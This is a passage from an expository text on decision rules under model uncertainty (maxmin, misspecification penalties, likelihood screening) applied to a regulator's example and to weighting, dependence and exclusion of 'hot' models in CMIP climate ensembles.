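In 2011 Hervé Crès, Itzhak Gilboa and Nicolas Vieille considered experts who each have a set of distributions instead of a single one. The experts and the decision maker all use maxmin. If she has to respect the experts' unanimous judgments, her worst-case value for an action is a weighted average of theirs, taken under the least favourable of the weightings she allows. Suppose one expert's worst-case loss from permitting is 8, another's is 20, and the second expert's weight can be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. The decision maker's worst-case loss is then 14. This method combines the experts'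 sets once the panel and the range of weights are settled, and an expert who isn't on the panel has no effect on the result.

### Adding a margin around the chosen models

Most of the theory that followed Wald assumes that the correct model is in the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* drops this assumption and divides distributions into two groups. Structured models have a substantive motivation, such as a scientific theory or parameters that the decision maker can interpret. Unstructured models are other distributions over the same states. They represent ways the structured models could be wrong, and nobody proposes them as explanations.

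Call the set of structured models *Q*. The criterion measures how far a distribution *p* is from a member *q* by relative entropy,

R(*p*‖*q*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) ln[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)],

where *s* runs over the possible states. The result is zero if the two are identical. It is large if *p* gives substantial probability to states that *q* treats as very unlikely. The decision maker finds the member of *Q* nearest to *p*, multiplies the distance by a positive number λ, and adds this penalty to the action's expected utility under *p*. The action's score is the lowest total over all distributions:

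V(*d*) = minₚ [ EUₚ(*d*) + λ min_{q∈Q} R(*p*‖*q*) ].

The decision maker then chooses the action with the highest score. A low λ means she fears misspecification a lot, because unstructured models then carry only a small penalty. As λ grows without limit, she ignores every model outside *Q*, and the criterion becomes maxmin over the structured models.

She doesn't have to search through every distribution, because the score also equals

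min_{q∈Q} −λ ln E_q[exp(−*u*(*d*)/λ)].

The exponential is the same as in the smooth rule, with 1/λ in place of *a*, but here it applies to the outcomes within each model rather than to the expected results of different models.

The regulator's example now needs more detail, since expected losses alone aren't enough. Suppose that permitting either causes no loss or leads to an accident with a loss of 100. The chance of an accident is 2 per cent under A, 6 under B, 8 under C and 20 under D, which gives the same expected losses as before. The regulator leaves D out. C is then the worst structured model, and the equivalent loss from permitting is

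λ ln(0.92 + 0.08 exp(100/λ)).

| λ | Accident chance in the distribution that sets the score | Equivalent loss from permitting | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of misspecification (λ infinite) | 8% | 8.0 | permit |
| 250 | 11.5% | 9.6 | permit |
| 200 | 12.5% | 10.1 | restrict |
| 100 | 19.1% | 12.9 | restrict |

When λ is below about 210, the regulator restricts, as it would have under maxmin with D in the set, so the criterion can correct a wrong omission. This works because D is fairly close to C, since both allow for accidents and disagree only about how often they happen.

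The correction is only partial. If restricting carried a sure loss of 15 instead of 10, a regulator that left D out would permit even at λ = 100, and would restrict only if λ fell below about 76. With D in the set, a regulator using plain maxmin would restrict without any allowance for misspecification.

So it still matters whether D counts as structured. If the outside researchers can explain why accidents would be so frequent, they have a case for including D in *Q*. If they only say that the rate might be 20 per cent, D is one of many unstructured possibilities and carries a penalty. The closest thing to an entry rule in this theory is the requirement of a substantive motivation, and the decision maker must still judge which motivations are good enough.

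### Omissions that the margin can't correct

For each action, the criterion searches only for distributions that make the action worse, so it doesn't protect against leaving out a model that predicts better outcomes. A regulator using it with models A to D would never account for the gain that the optimistic model E predicts from permitting, however low λ is.

In one variant of the example, E implied that restricting would cause a loss of 25, and the maxmin choice switched to permitting when the regulator admitted this version of E. The misspecification criterion can't produce that switch unless somebody puts E, or another model that allows for harm from restricting, into *Q*. Under A, B, C and D, the loss of 10 from restricting is certain. A distribution that gives any other loss a positive chance therefore has infinite relative entropy from all four, so restricting keeps its score at every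 λ.

Choosing another measure of distance within the same theory wouldn't help. One of the theory's axioms requires the decision maker to be indifferent between two actions if they have the same result with probability one under every structured model. The paper's representation theorem then implies an infinite penalty on any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under every structured model.

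A tiny probability can have the opposite effect. Suppose permitting could also cause a disaster with a loss of 5,000. If the disaster has zero probability under every member of *Q*, it has no effect on the score. If its probability under C is one in 10,000, the expected loss under C rises by only 0.5, but at λ = 200 the equivalent loss from permitting jumps from 10.1 to about 3,160. Rounding a very small probability down to zero may therefore be the modeller's most important choice in the analysis. This sensitivity is also a reason to distrust a low λ when losses can be very large, because one barely supported number can then determine the policy.

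As under maxmin, adding structured models can't raise the best score available if λ stays constant. But *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* notes that a larger set may give the decision maker less reason to fear misspecification, so she could raise λ. If a regulator starts with A and B and uses λ = 100, the equivalent loss from permitting is 9.8. If it then admits C and decides that it has covered the possibilities, it can stop allowing for misspecification, and the loss falls to 8. A wide search for models can therefore partly replace an allowance for misspecification. The theory doesn't specify how much λ should rise after such a search.

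### Setting the size of the margin

Lars Peter Hansen, who helped develop the criterion, had earlier worked with the economist Thomas Sargent on choosing the penalty for a single reference model. They proposed using a detection error probability, which measures how hard it would be to tell the worst-case distribution from the reference with the data available. They saw more reason to guard against alternatives that could easily have gone undetected in the data than against ones that would almost certainly have been detected.

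The calculation starts with a trial value of λ and the worst-case distribution it produces. The analyst then imagines a data set as large as the actual one and picks either the reference or the worst-case distribution, whichever makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of two error rates, the rate of picking the worst-case distribution when the reference is true and the rate of picking the reference when the worst-case distribution is true. It is 50 per cent if the distributions are identical and approaches zero as they become easier to distinguish. The analyst adjusts λ until the probability reaches a chosen target.

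Suppose the regulator has records of comparable activities that it permitted in the past, and takes C as the reference. The approximate detection error probabilities are:

| λ | With 50 past cases | With 200 past cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 34% | 20% |
| 200 | 30% | 14% |
| 100 | 12% | 1% |

With a target of 20 per cent and 50 cases, λ has to be between 100 and 200, so the regulator restricts. With the same target and 200 cases, λ is about 250, so the regulator permits. More data shrink the margin, as they should. The method also gives a rough idea of how serious omitting D would be. An analyst would confuse C and D about 10 per cent of the time with 50 cases, but less than 1 per cent of the time with 200.

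The target is a convention. With 200 cases and a target of 10 per cent instead of 20, the regulator would need a λ below 200 and would restrict. But a target is easier to discuss than a value of λ, because people can understand what it means for two models to be hard to tell apart with a given set of records.

The method also needs data that bear on the disagreement. If two models make the same predictions about everything observed so far and differ only about the future, the detection error probability is 50 per cent however different their forecasts are, and the data put no limit on the margin. Climate policy is close to this case because past records are a weak test of long-run forecasts. Heal and Millner cite work by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton showing that disagreement between climate models is the largest source of uncertainty about global temperature 20 to 50 years ahead.

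## Can a collection of climate models serve as the prior set?

Climate policymakers rarely have to assemble a set of models from scratch, because one already exists. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, has collected simulations from modelling centres around the world since 1995. The centres all run the same experiments, such as a simulation of the climate since the nineteenth century and another in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, explain that any centre may in principle apply to have its results archived if its model meets the project's technical standards. Nobody checks whether the model adds anything the others lack.

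CMIP began as a way to compare models and find the errors they share. Researchers only later began to treat the spread of its results as a measure of uncertainty about the future climate. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) discusses how hard it is to interpret what it calls an "ensemble of opportunity". The ensemble consists of models from whichever centres had the resources and interest to take part.

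If a ministry adopts this collection as its prior set, the models may cover too narrow a range. A separate problem is that many of them are near-copies of one another.

### A collection of best guesses

Each centre builds and tunes its model to give the most accurate projections it can, so it has little reason to submit a version it considers unlikely but possible. Knutti (2007) described the models in CMIP3, the project's third phase, as a "collection of best guesses" and thought they were more likely to understate the uncertainty than to overstate it. The philosopher Wendy Parker has made the same point. Jebeile and Crucifix, who build on her work, note that the way the collection is built undersamples the tails of the distribution, although unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal for political decisions.

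Suppose thirty teams study the activity the regulator may permit or restrict. Every team thinks the expected loss from permitting is probably about 7 but could be as high as 20. If each submits only its best estimate, the thirty figures might run from 5 to 9. The loss from restricting is 10, so a regulator using maxmin permits the activity, even though every team thinks the expected loss could be much larger. Asking another thirty teams would not help if they also sent only their best estimates.

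Shared errors can also make the range too narrow. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, warned that the models in such ensembles share systematic errors and can't cover all possible model configurations because resources are limited. If every model leaves out the same process, the real climate could lie outside their range.

The range can also widen without anyone planning it. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson report in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that the standard deviation of climate sensitivity across models rose from 0.73°C in CMIP5 to 1.06°C in CMIP6. Several CMIP6 models have a sensitivity well above the range that the IPCC considers plausible, and whether to exclude them is a separate question. The worst case in the archive can therefore change a lot from one phase to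 the next, depending on which models the centres submit.

### Tracing shared code

In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti compared how surface temperature and precipitation vary across the globe and over time in different climate models. They used control simulations, in which greenhouse gases stay constant. A clustering method joined the most similar models first, then joined the resulting groups until all the models were on one family tree. Models that shared components tended to be close together on the tree. But *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a tree gives no method of correcting for the dependence between models.

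Kuma and colleagues used publications, CMIP records and the modelling centres' websites to trace the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They concentrated on the atmosphere because models' disagreement about clouds accounts for most of their disagreement about climate sensitivity. They grouped models with the same oldest ancestor into families. A 2022 draft of the work identifies 14 families, and a presentation with the same title (Kuma, 2023) has 12.

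In the draft, three families contribute about 70 per cent of the CMIP6 model runs, counting each configuration or resolution of a model as a separate run. The three largest families contributed 52 per cent in CMIP5 and 50 per cent in CMIP3. The biggest family descends from the Community Climate Model (CCM) of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. It grew from 3 runs in CMIP3 to 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6, according to the counts in *Supplement for Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022).

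A family's size depends heavily on access to its code. The CCM code is public, and many European centres have a licence for the code behind the second-largest family, which comes from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. Models with private code have few descendants. An analyst who weights every run equally is therefore partly weighting the models by their licensing terms.

To correct for this, Kuma and colleagues give equal weight to the oldest ancestors and divide that weight at each branch of the tree. If model A has two descendants, B and C, and C has two of its own, D and E, then D and E each get less weight than B. In the draft, the unweighted average sensitivity is about 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and weighting by ancestry reduces the difference to 0.06°C.

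The published figures are less striking. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, reports in a summary of the journal article that weighting lowers the CMIP6 average by about 0.25°C and hardly changes the CMIP5 average. That would leave roughly half the difference between the two averages. Most of the increase from CMIP5 to CMIP6 came from six models in the British Hadley Centre's family and about as many in the CCM family.

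This is good evidence that copies can noticeably shift an ensemble's average, but weaker evidence that the weighted average is closer to the truth. Sensitivity could have risen in CMIP6 because the physics improved, in which case a weighting that removed the increase would be a mistake. In the draft, the same weights widened the gap between the phases from 114 to 186 milliwatts per square metre on another measure, the initial heating caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

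Related models can give different results. The six Hadley models in CMIP6 have similar, above-average climate sensitivities, but sensitivities in the CCM and ECMWF families vary widely around the average. One reason is that each centre has to tune an inherited component to work with the rest of its model, which can change the results substantially.

### How to define dependence

One advantage of counting shared code is that an analyst can do it before seeing any results. In 2018 the climate scientist Julien Boé recorded which CMIP5 models used the same atmosphere, ocean, land or sea-ice component, and found that sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably more alike. But he had to rely on version numbers, which modelling centres assign differently. For example, he counted versions 4 and 4.5 of a land model as the same component, though two such versions could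 differ a lot.

Another approach looks for errors that the models have in common. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 CMIP3 models and estimated that the ensemble was worth only about eight independent ones. A simple formula shows how quickly correlation can reduce the number. If *n* models have equally large errors and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

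*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent models. With 24 models, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough to bring this down to eight.

In *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) argue that even eight is far too high a count of independent models, if "independent" means that each model's error is a separate draw from a distribution centred on zero. Each model would then be as likely to overestimate climate sensitivity as to underestimate it, and the chance that all eight err in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The range of sensitivities in CMIP3, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would therefore contain the true value with more than 99 per cent confidence. They find such confidence unrealistic given the limitations that all climate models share.

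They blame the assumption that independent models scatter around the truth. Knutti and colleagues found in 2010 that the average of the CMIP3 models doesn't converge on the observations as the number of models grows. If the assumption were correct, the average would converge, and modellers could predict the future climate as precisely as they liked by building more models of the same quality and averaging them.

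Craig Bishop and Gab Abramowitz proposed a different standard in 2013. The weather and slower natural fluctuations would have been different if the planet had started from a slightly different state, so the observed climate is itself one draw from a distribution of possible climates. A perfect model would produce another draw from the same distribution. Call the observed climate *O* and the results of two perfect, independent models *M*₁ and *M*₂, and let *v* be the variance of each. The models' errors are *M*₁ − *O* and *M*₂ − *O*. Each error has variance 2*v*, and because *O* appears in both, their covariance is *v*. The correlation is

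*v* / 2*v* = 0.5.

The errors of independent models should therefore have a correlation of one half, not zero. The average of *n* such models has an error variance of *v* + *v*/*n*, which stays above *v* however large *n* is.

Under this standard, 24 models with an error correlation of 0.5 are fully independent, whereas the earlier formula gives an effective number below two. An "effective number of models" therefore means little unless the analyst also defines independence.

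Annan and Hargreaves prefer to start from probability theory, where two events are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose a researcher knows the overall distribution of an ensemble's results and has to predict one model's output. If seeing the output of a second, named model wouldn't change her prediction, the two models are independent for her.

They tested this on 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs from the same centre. For each pair, they took one model's output as known and tried to identify its partner among the 24 other outputs, which were unlabelled. They ranked the candidates by similarity to the known model and gave them probabilities in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The correct candidate typically got a probability of about 0.09, compared with 0.04 if all candidates were equally likely. By this definition, models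 from the same centre are therefore dependent, but knowing one model's output still leaves much uncertainty about the other's.

The method also produces a weight. Suppose that the best prediction of a new model lies a fraction α of the way from the ensemble average to its known relative. The new model is then expected to pull the average towards the relative with α times the relative's own force. For the pair to have the same pull as the relative had alone, each member needs a weight *w* such that

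*w*(1 + α) = 1, or *w* = 1/(1 + α).

Two exact copies have α = 1 and get half a vote each. Annan and Hargreaves found that α = 0.4 worked well for CMIP3 models from the same centre, which gives each model in a pair about 0.7 of a vote.

Under this definition, independence depends on what the researcher knows. Someone who doesn't know that two centres share code has no reason to revise her prediction, so for her the models are independent. That may suit an individual scientist, but it's awkward for a public body, which could treat copies as separate models because nobody had told it they were copies. Abramowitz and colleagues want a formal requirement for centres to document their models' structure and development and to release the source code.

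### Agreement without copying

Two models can give similar results because both are accurate. If each is within one unit of the real climate on some measure of distance, they can't be more than two units from each other. Inaccurate models can be much further apart. A rule that discounts models with similar output will therefore tend to discount accurate ones, unless it also rewards accuracy.

Annan and Hargreaves found that two CMIP3 models, one from the French centre CNRM and one from GFDL, a US government laboratory, produced unusually similar temperature patterns, although the models had no obvious connection. They argue against reducing the weight of such models, because the agreement may reflect something true about the climate.

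Shared code isn't conclusive evidence of dependence either. Every climate model has to represent the motion of air and water, and using the same standard equations for it doesn't make two models redundant. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence matters only for processes that observations don't tightly constrain. Clouds are the obvious example. A centre may also have built on another centre's model because it was the best available. Kuma and colleagues acknowledge that giving less weight to the models descended from it could then prevent the ensemble from converging on the right answer.

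Researchers can't tell from output alone why two models agree. Kuma and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which hydrologists built a large family of river models from interchangeable parts, so they knew which models shared parts. When they tried to infer these relationships from the models' output, they largely failed. The best evidence that two models are redundant is therefore known common ancestry together with similar errors in the processes that matter for the decision.

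### Weighting by performance and independence

The most widely used weighting formula in this field combines accuracy with similarity. Knutti, Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues developed it, and Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied it to CMIP6 in 2020, which gave less future warming than the unweighted models. The weight of model *i*, before scaling so that all the weights add up to one, is

*w*ᵢ = exp[−(*D*ᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σⱼ exp[−(*S*ᵢⱼ/σ_S)²]),

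where *D*ᵢ is the distance between the model's output and observations, *S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models *i* and *j*, and *j* runs over all the other models. The numerator falls as the model's fit to the observations gets worse. The denominator is close to 1 for a model with no near neighbours and close to 2 for one with an exact copy. The analyst chooses σ_D, which determines how severely the formula punishes a poor fit, and σ_S, which determines how close two models have to be to count as near-copies.

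In a hypothetical set of three models, P and Q are almost identical, with outputs 0.2 apart, and R is 1.5 from both. With σ_S = 0.5, the similarity term is exp(−0.16), or 0.85, for P and Q, and practically zero for R paired with either. If all three fit the observations equally well, P and Q each have a weight of 1/1.85, or 0.54, and R has a weight of 1. After scaling, P and Q together have 52 per cent of the total weight and R has 48 per cent.

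The last two rows of the table assume that P and Q are each 0.6 from the observations and R is 0.9 away.

| Setting | P and Q together | R |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 67% | 33% |
| σ_S = 0.1, equal fit | 66% | 34% |
| σ_S = 0.5, equal fit | 52% | 48% |
| σ_S = 2, equal fit | 63% | 37% |
| σ_S = 0.5, σ_D = 1.2 | 60% | 40% |
| σ_S = 0.5, σ_D = 0.6 | 79% | 21% |

If σ_S is very small, P and Q don't count as near-copies. If it is very large, all three models count as near-copies of one another, so R loses most of its advantage. A strict performance test can also outweigh the correction for copying, giving P and Q together more weight than if every model counted equally.

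Analysts can check their settings by treating one model's simulation as if it were the real climate. They fit the weights to that model's past and see whether the weighted average of the other models predicts its future better than the plain average does. They repeat this with each model in turn, first removing near-copies of the model being predicted, which would make the test too easy. Abramowitz and colleagues consider such tests essential but not sufficient. If all the models make the same mistake, they will predict the real climate badly even though they predict one another well.

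The tests sometimes expose a bad choice. Nadja Herger and colleagues selected a subset of models with a small error in average temperature since 1956, and that subset also did well on simulated temperatures for the rest of this century. When they selected on the temperature trend instead, the improvement didn't carry over to the future. They also found that choosing models by performance alone, ignoring dependence between them, can give a worse average than choosing them at random.

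*Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) estimates the dependence between models from their output, as part of a larger statistical model, instead of choosing a similarity scale. For 2070–2100, the paper's average temperature is about 0.8°C below the plain average in central North America and about 0.5°C above it in East Asia. These corrections are small compared with the remaining uncertainty, since the paper's 90 per cent intervals are 3 to 6°C wide.

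For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend the much simpler approach of taking one model from each institution, removing near-copies that came from different institutions, and keeping models from the same institution if they differ substantially. The exceptions matter because institutions so often share code. In Kuma and colleagues' draft, giving each institution equal weight increased the overall difference in climate feedbacks between CMIP5 and CMIP6 by more than a third, while weighting by code ancestry reduced it by almost half.

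### What each rule needs from the ensemble

In the regulator's example, copies directly affected only the rules that use weights. Under the smooth rule, the equivalent loss from permitting was 11.5. Adding a copy of model A and counting it in full lowered this loss to 10.2. Giving A and its copy a weight of 0.7 each, as Annan and Hargreaves suggest for models from the same centre, lowered it to 10.9 instead.

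Maxmin and minimax regret need the models that nobody submitted, and the weighting formulas can't supply them. Copies still do some indirect harm, because an ensemble with fewer distinct models has fewer chances to include an extreme one. If *n* models were drawn independently at random from everything that experts consider plausible, the chance of missing the most pessimistic 5 per cent would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 29 per cent for 24 draws and 66 per cent for eight. Minimax regret also needs the most optimistic 5 per cent, and the chance of missing at least one end would be about 50 per cent for 24 draws and 90 per cent for eight. Real ensembles probably do worse, since modelling centres aim for the middle of the plausible range.

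A correction designed for averages can therefore be harmful under maxmin. Keeping one model from each family may improve the average, but the 17 CCM models in Kuma and colleagues' analysis have widely different sensitivities. An analyst who keeps only one from the middle of that range drops the most extreme model, which may have determined the decision. Under maxmin, it is safer to keep every model in the family and look for models missing from the set.

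### Designing an ensemble

Researchers can look for missing possibilities by varying the settings of a single model. Climate models contain many parameters whose best values nobody knows, such as those that govern how clouds form within a grid cell. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers run the same model many times with different plausible values, which can include combinations that no modelling centre would submit as its best guess. Such experiments have produced markedly different projections from the same model.

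The possibilities in this case are clearly defined because they are ranges of parameter values, and researchers with enough computing power could cover them systematically. But every member has the same structure as the original model. If that structure represents clouds wrongly, there may be no choice of parameters that corrects the error.

Covering different model structures is much harder. Jebeile and Crucifix consider treating a climate model as a combination of interchangeable modules, such as atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. An algorithm could then sample the possible combinations, instead of relying on the models that centres choose to submit. Five versions of each of six modules would give 15,625 combinations, even before varying any parameters. Most would also need tuning to give sensible results, because modellers often adjust one component to compensate for errors in another.

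Researchers would still have to decide which modules to list. Parker argues that surveying every structure that might be adequate would mean considering all the algorithms that today's computers could run. Researchers would first have to use their background knowledge to narrow these to a finite collection, and even then it isn't obvious what sampling it systematically would mean. So a designed ensemble still requires a choice of members, but that choice happens earlier and is at least explicit.

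Jebeile and Crucifix offer a second view, in which a model is the accumulated result of many expert judgments about what to represent and how, so an ensemble is a sample of modelling teams. This view takes account of the social process through which scientists come to trust a model, and of the values that influence what they choose to represent. Another way to widen the range, on this view, could be to seek out teams with different training and priorities, or to ask existing teams for the most extreme version they could defend alongside their best guess.

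CMIP7, the current phase, hasn't adopted either kind of design. Its organisers have set up a fast track of priority experiments to supply the next IPCC assessment, but participation is still voluntary and each centre chooses which model to run.

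## Should a model that fits the evidence badly be excluded?

CMIP's entry conditions are technical, so anyone who uses its archive as a prior set still has to decide what to do about models that match observations badly. The obvious answer is to drop them. A standard statistical measure of the mismatch is a model's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that model. If the data have a probability of 0.5 under one model and 0.02 under another, they favour the first by 25 to 1.

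In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) turn this into a rule for revising a prior set. The decision maker keeps every model whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the highest likelihood, then applies maxmin to those models. Suppose the likelihoods in the regulator's example are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.02 for D.

| α | Models kept | Largest loss from permitting | Maxmin advice |
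|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | A, B, C, D | 20 | restrict |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 8 | permit |
| 0.3 | A, B | 6 | permit |
| 0.7 | A | 2 | permit |

D's likelihood is 4 per cent of A's, so the advice changes when α passes 0.04. A regulator that already knows the likelihoods therefore chooses the policy by choosing α. The same problem arises with Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold.

Conventional significance levels offer some guidance in choosing α. When the models are different values of a single unknown quantity and there are plenty of data, the rule is equivalent to a standard likelihood-ratio test with a critical value of −2 ln α. An α of 0.1 then corresponds to a significance level of about 3 per cent, and an α of 0.03 to a level of 0.8 per cent. The customary 5 per cent level gives an α of about 0.15, which would drop D, but that level was not designed for this regulator's problem.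 Epstein and Schneider offer no axioms for this part of their model, and defend it as a plausible account of how people learn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, which also has a free parameter.

The rule has a clear advantage over a permanent ban because the decision maker repeats the test whenever new data arrive, so a dropped model can return. In the version of the example with accidents, the probability of an accident is 2 per cent under A and 20 per cent under D. Suppose α is 0.1. After twelve comparable cases without an accident, D's likelihood is 9 per cent of A's, so D drops out and the regulator permits. If the thirteenth case ends in an accident, D's likelihood rises to 47 per cent of the best model's, and the regulator restricts again. Ten more cases without an accident would remove D again.

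These reversals are reasonable responses to the evidence, but they depend on new comparable cases. A regulator that restricts the activity everywhere produces no such cases of its own, so D could stay in the set because there is nothing to test it against.

### The "hot" climate models

Climate scientists have argued about excluding models since the CMIP6 results appeared. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues called for screening in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, and explained their reasoning in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022). The IPCC's 2021 report gave climate sensitivity a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C (at least 66 per cent probability) and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C (at least 90 per cent). About a fifth of the CMIP6 models fall outside the very likely range. Eighteen per cent have a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27 per cent are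 more sensitive than any model in CMIP5.

Several studies had found that the most sensitive climate models reproduce historical temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. A 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from historical records, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes, and estimated a narrower range of climate sensitivity than the models gave.

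In response, the IPCC stopped using the plain average for its main temperature projections. It averaged three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with observed warming, then combined the result with an emulator, a simple climate model tuned to the assessed sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, this lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the plain CMIP6 average.

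The report also made more use of results at a given level of warming, rather than at a given date. To study a world that is 2°C warmer, a researcher takes each model's output from the years when that model reaches 2°C. A hot model reaches 2°C early, but its results for rainfall or heatwaves at that level can still be used. Researchers can therefore keep every model without settling the dispute over climate sensitivity. This works less well for policymakers who need to know when 2°C will arrive, because estimating the date requires a judgement about sensitivity.

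The IPCC's adjusted projections covered only global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local impacts still had to use the original models. Hausfather and colleagues suggested screening those models by transient climate response (TCR), the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year. Keeping only models within the IPCC's likely range for TCR, 1.4 to 2.2°C, closely reproduces the adjusted projections and discards 40 per cent of the models. A similar screen based on climate sensitivity discards 60 per cent.

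These thresholds are strict by the standard of Epstein and Schneider's rule. If the IPCC's assessment were a bell curve, a value at the edge of the likely range would have 0.63 times the probability density of the central value. Setting α at 0.63 in the regulator's example would leave only A. A value at the edge of the very likely range would have 0.26 times the central density, so a cut-off there would still be stricter than 0.1.

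The screen's severity makes sense because Hausfather and colleagues wanted impact studies to have a realistic average and spread. They suggest using the models that pass the screen for likely outcomes and keeping the hot, more sensitive models to study unlikely but severe risks. By the IPCC's definition, there is up to a one-in-three probability that the truth lies outside the likely range. A ministry that applied maxmin only to the models that pass would be using a set designed for averages in a rule that depends on the worst case.

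Others want to keep the hot models in ordinary impact studies too. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied to the comment with a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Römer, Huang and Römer (2025), in *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*, summarise the letter's argument that an unexpectedly hot model with sound physics may represent a very important scenario. They add that the observed climate is only one of those that the same emissions could have produced, so a model that misses the observed temperatures may be simulating another. That is a good reason to tolerate moderate misses, but it doesn't apply to a model that warms too fast in all its runs.

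Global temperature may also be the wrong test for a local question. *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024), from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports on a study that found global warming is not always a good guide to regional change. Hausfather and colleagues partly agree, and give the example of drought in south-western North America, which differs greatly between models for reasons that have little to do with the models' sensitivity.

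Testing models against other evidence can exclude different ones. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (Ricard, Falasca and colleagues, 2024) compared patterns of sea-surface temperature in models and observations. The historical patterns excluded models with middling climate sensitivity, but not those below 3°C or those at 4.5°C and above. Excluding the middling models would change little under maxmin or minimax regret, because these rules rarely depend on the middle of the set.

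### Testing the low end

If a poor fit is grounds for exclusion, the same standard should apply to models that warm too little. One test uses the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the solar energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, which satellites have measured since 2001. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compares these measurements with CMIP6 simulations for 2001 to 2023.

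The trend in the total imbalance had no clear relationship with climate sensitivity, but the trends in its two parts did. As the surface warms, the planet radiates more heat to space, and it also absorbs more sunlight because snow and ice shrink and clouds change. Both trends are strong in the satellite record but weak in low-sensitivity models, where they offset each other to give a similar total. Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less was outside the observed range. For a model with a sensitivity of 2.5°C to match the observations, the warming effect of declining air pollution would have to be at least 50 per cent larger than it is in the models.

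The 2022 screen based on climate sensitivity keeps models between 2.5 and 2.93°C, although the satellite record is evidence against them, and drops all models above 4°C. But the satellite record doesn't support the hottest models. Those with a sensitivity of 4°C or more vary widely, and one of them, the British model HadGEM3, has much stronger trends than the satellites measured.

The temperature evidence against hot models has also come into question. The eastern Pacific cooled in recent decades, which slowed global warming, whereas models simulated warming there. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, concluded that estimates based on observed warming had therefore been too low. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*,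 removed an estimate of such natural variability from the temperature record and added the satellite data. Their 90 per cent range for TCR is 1.9 to 2.6°C, but the paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

Boardman, Clarke and colleagues disagree in a peer-reviewed study from June 2026, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*. They used the relationship between past warming and TCR across models, with observations up to 2024, to estimate a 90 per cent TCR range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. The difference greatly affects which models enter the set. The table applies three ranges to 29 of the CMIP6 models for which Boardman and colleagues list a TCR.

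| Range for TCR | Too low | Kept | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC likely range, 1.4–2.2°C | 2 | 20 | 7 |
| Boardman and colleagues, 1.28–2.33°C | 0 | 24 | 5 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues, 1.9–2.6°C | 14 | 12 | 3 |

The IPCC range excludes seven models as too hot, but four of them fall inside Gyuleva and colleagues' range. Of the twenty models that the IPCC range keeps, twelve fall below Gyuleva and colleagues' range. An analyst who screened the archive in 2022 and again in 2026 could end up with a largely different set, depending on which study she trusted.

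The effect of an uneven test depends on the decision rule. In the regulator's example, A is never the worst case for permitting, so the maxmin choice is the same whether or not a test excludes A. With equal weights, the average loss from permitting is 5.3 if the regulator drops only D, 11.3 if it drops only A and 7 if it drops both. Someone who checked only the alarming models for errors would therefore get a lower average loss than someone who checked all of them, without falsifying any results.

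The whole ensemble can also fit the evidence badly. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reports work by Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues (2025) showing that Earth's energy imbalance is now almost double what climate models predicted. The likelihood threshold can't detect this kind of failure, because it compares each model only with the best one, which always passes. An absolute standard could detect it, but a strict one might exclude every model. When every model fits badly in the same respect, the decision maker needs an allowance for misspecification more than a cut-off.

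### Weighting instead of excluding

Bayesian model averaging replaces the cut-off with weights. The analyst gives each model an initial weight, multiplies it by the model's likelihood, and scales the results so they add up to one. If the regulator starts with equal weights, A gets 54 per cent, B 33, C 11 and D 2. The average loss from permitting is then 4.3, and the smooth rule with *a* = 0.1 gives 5.1, so the regulator permits under both.

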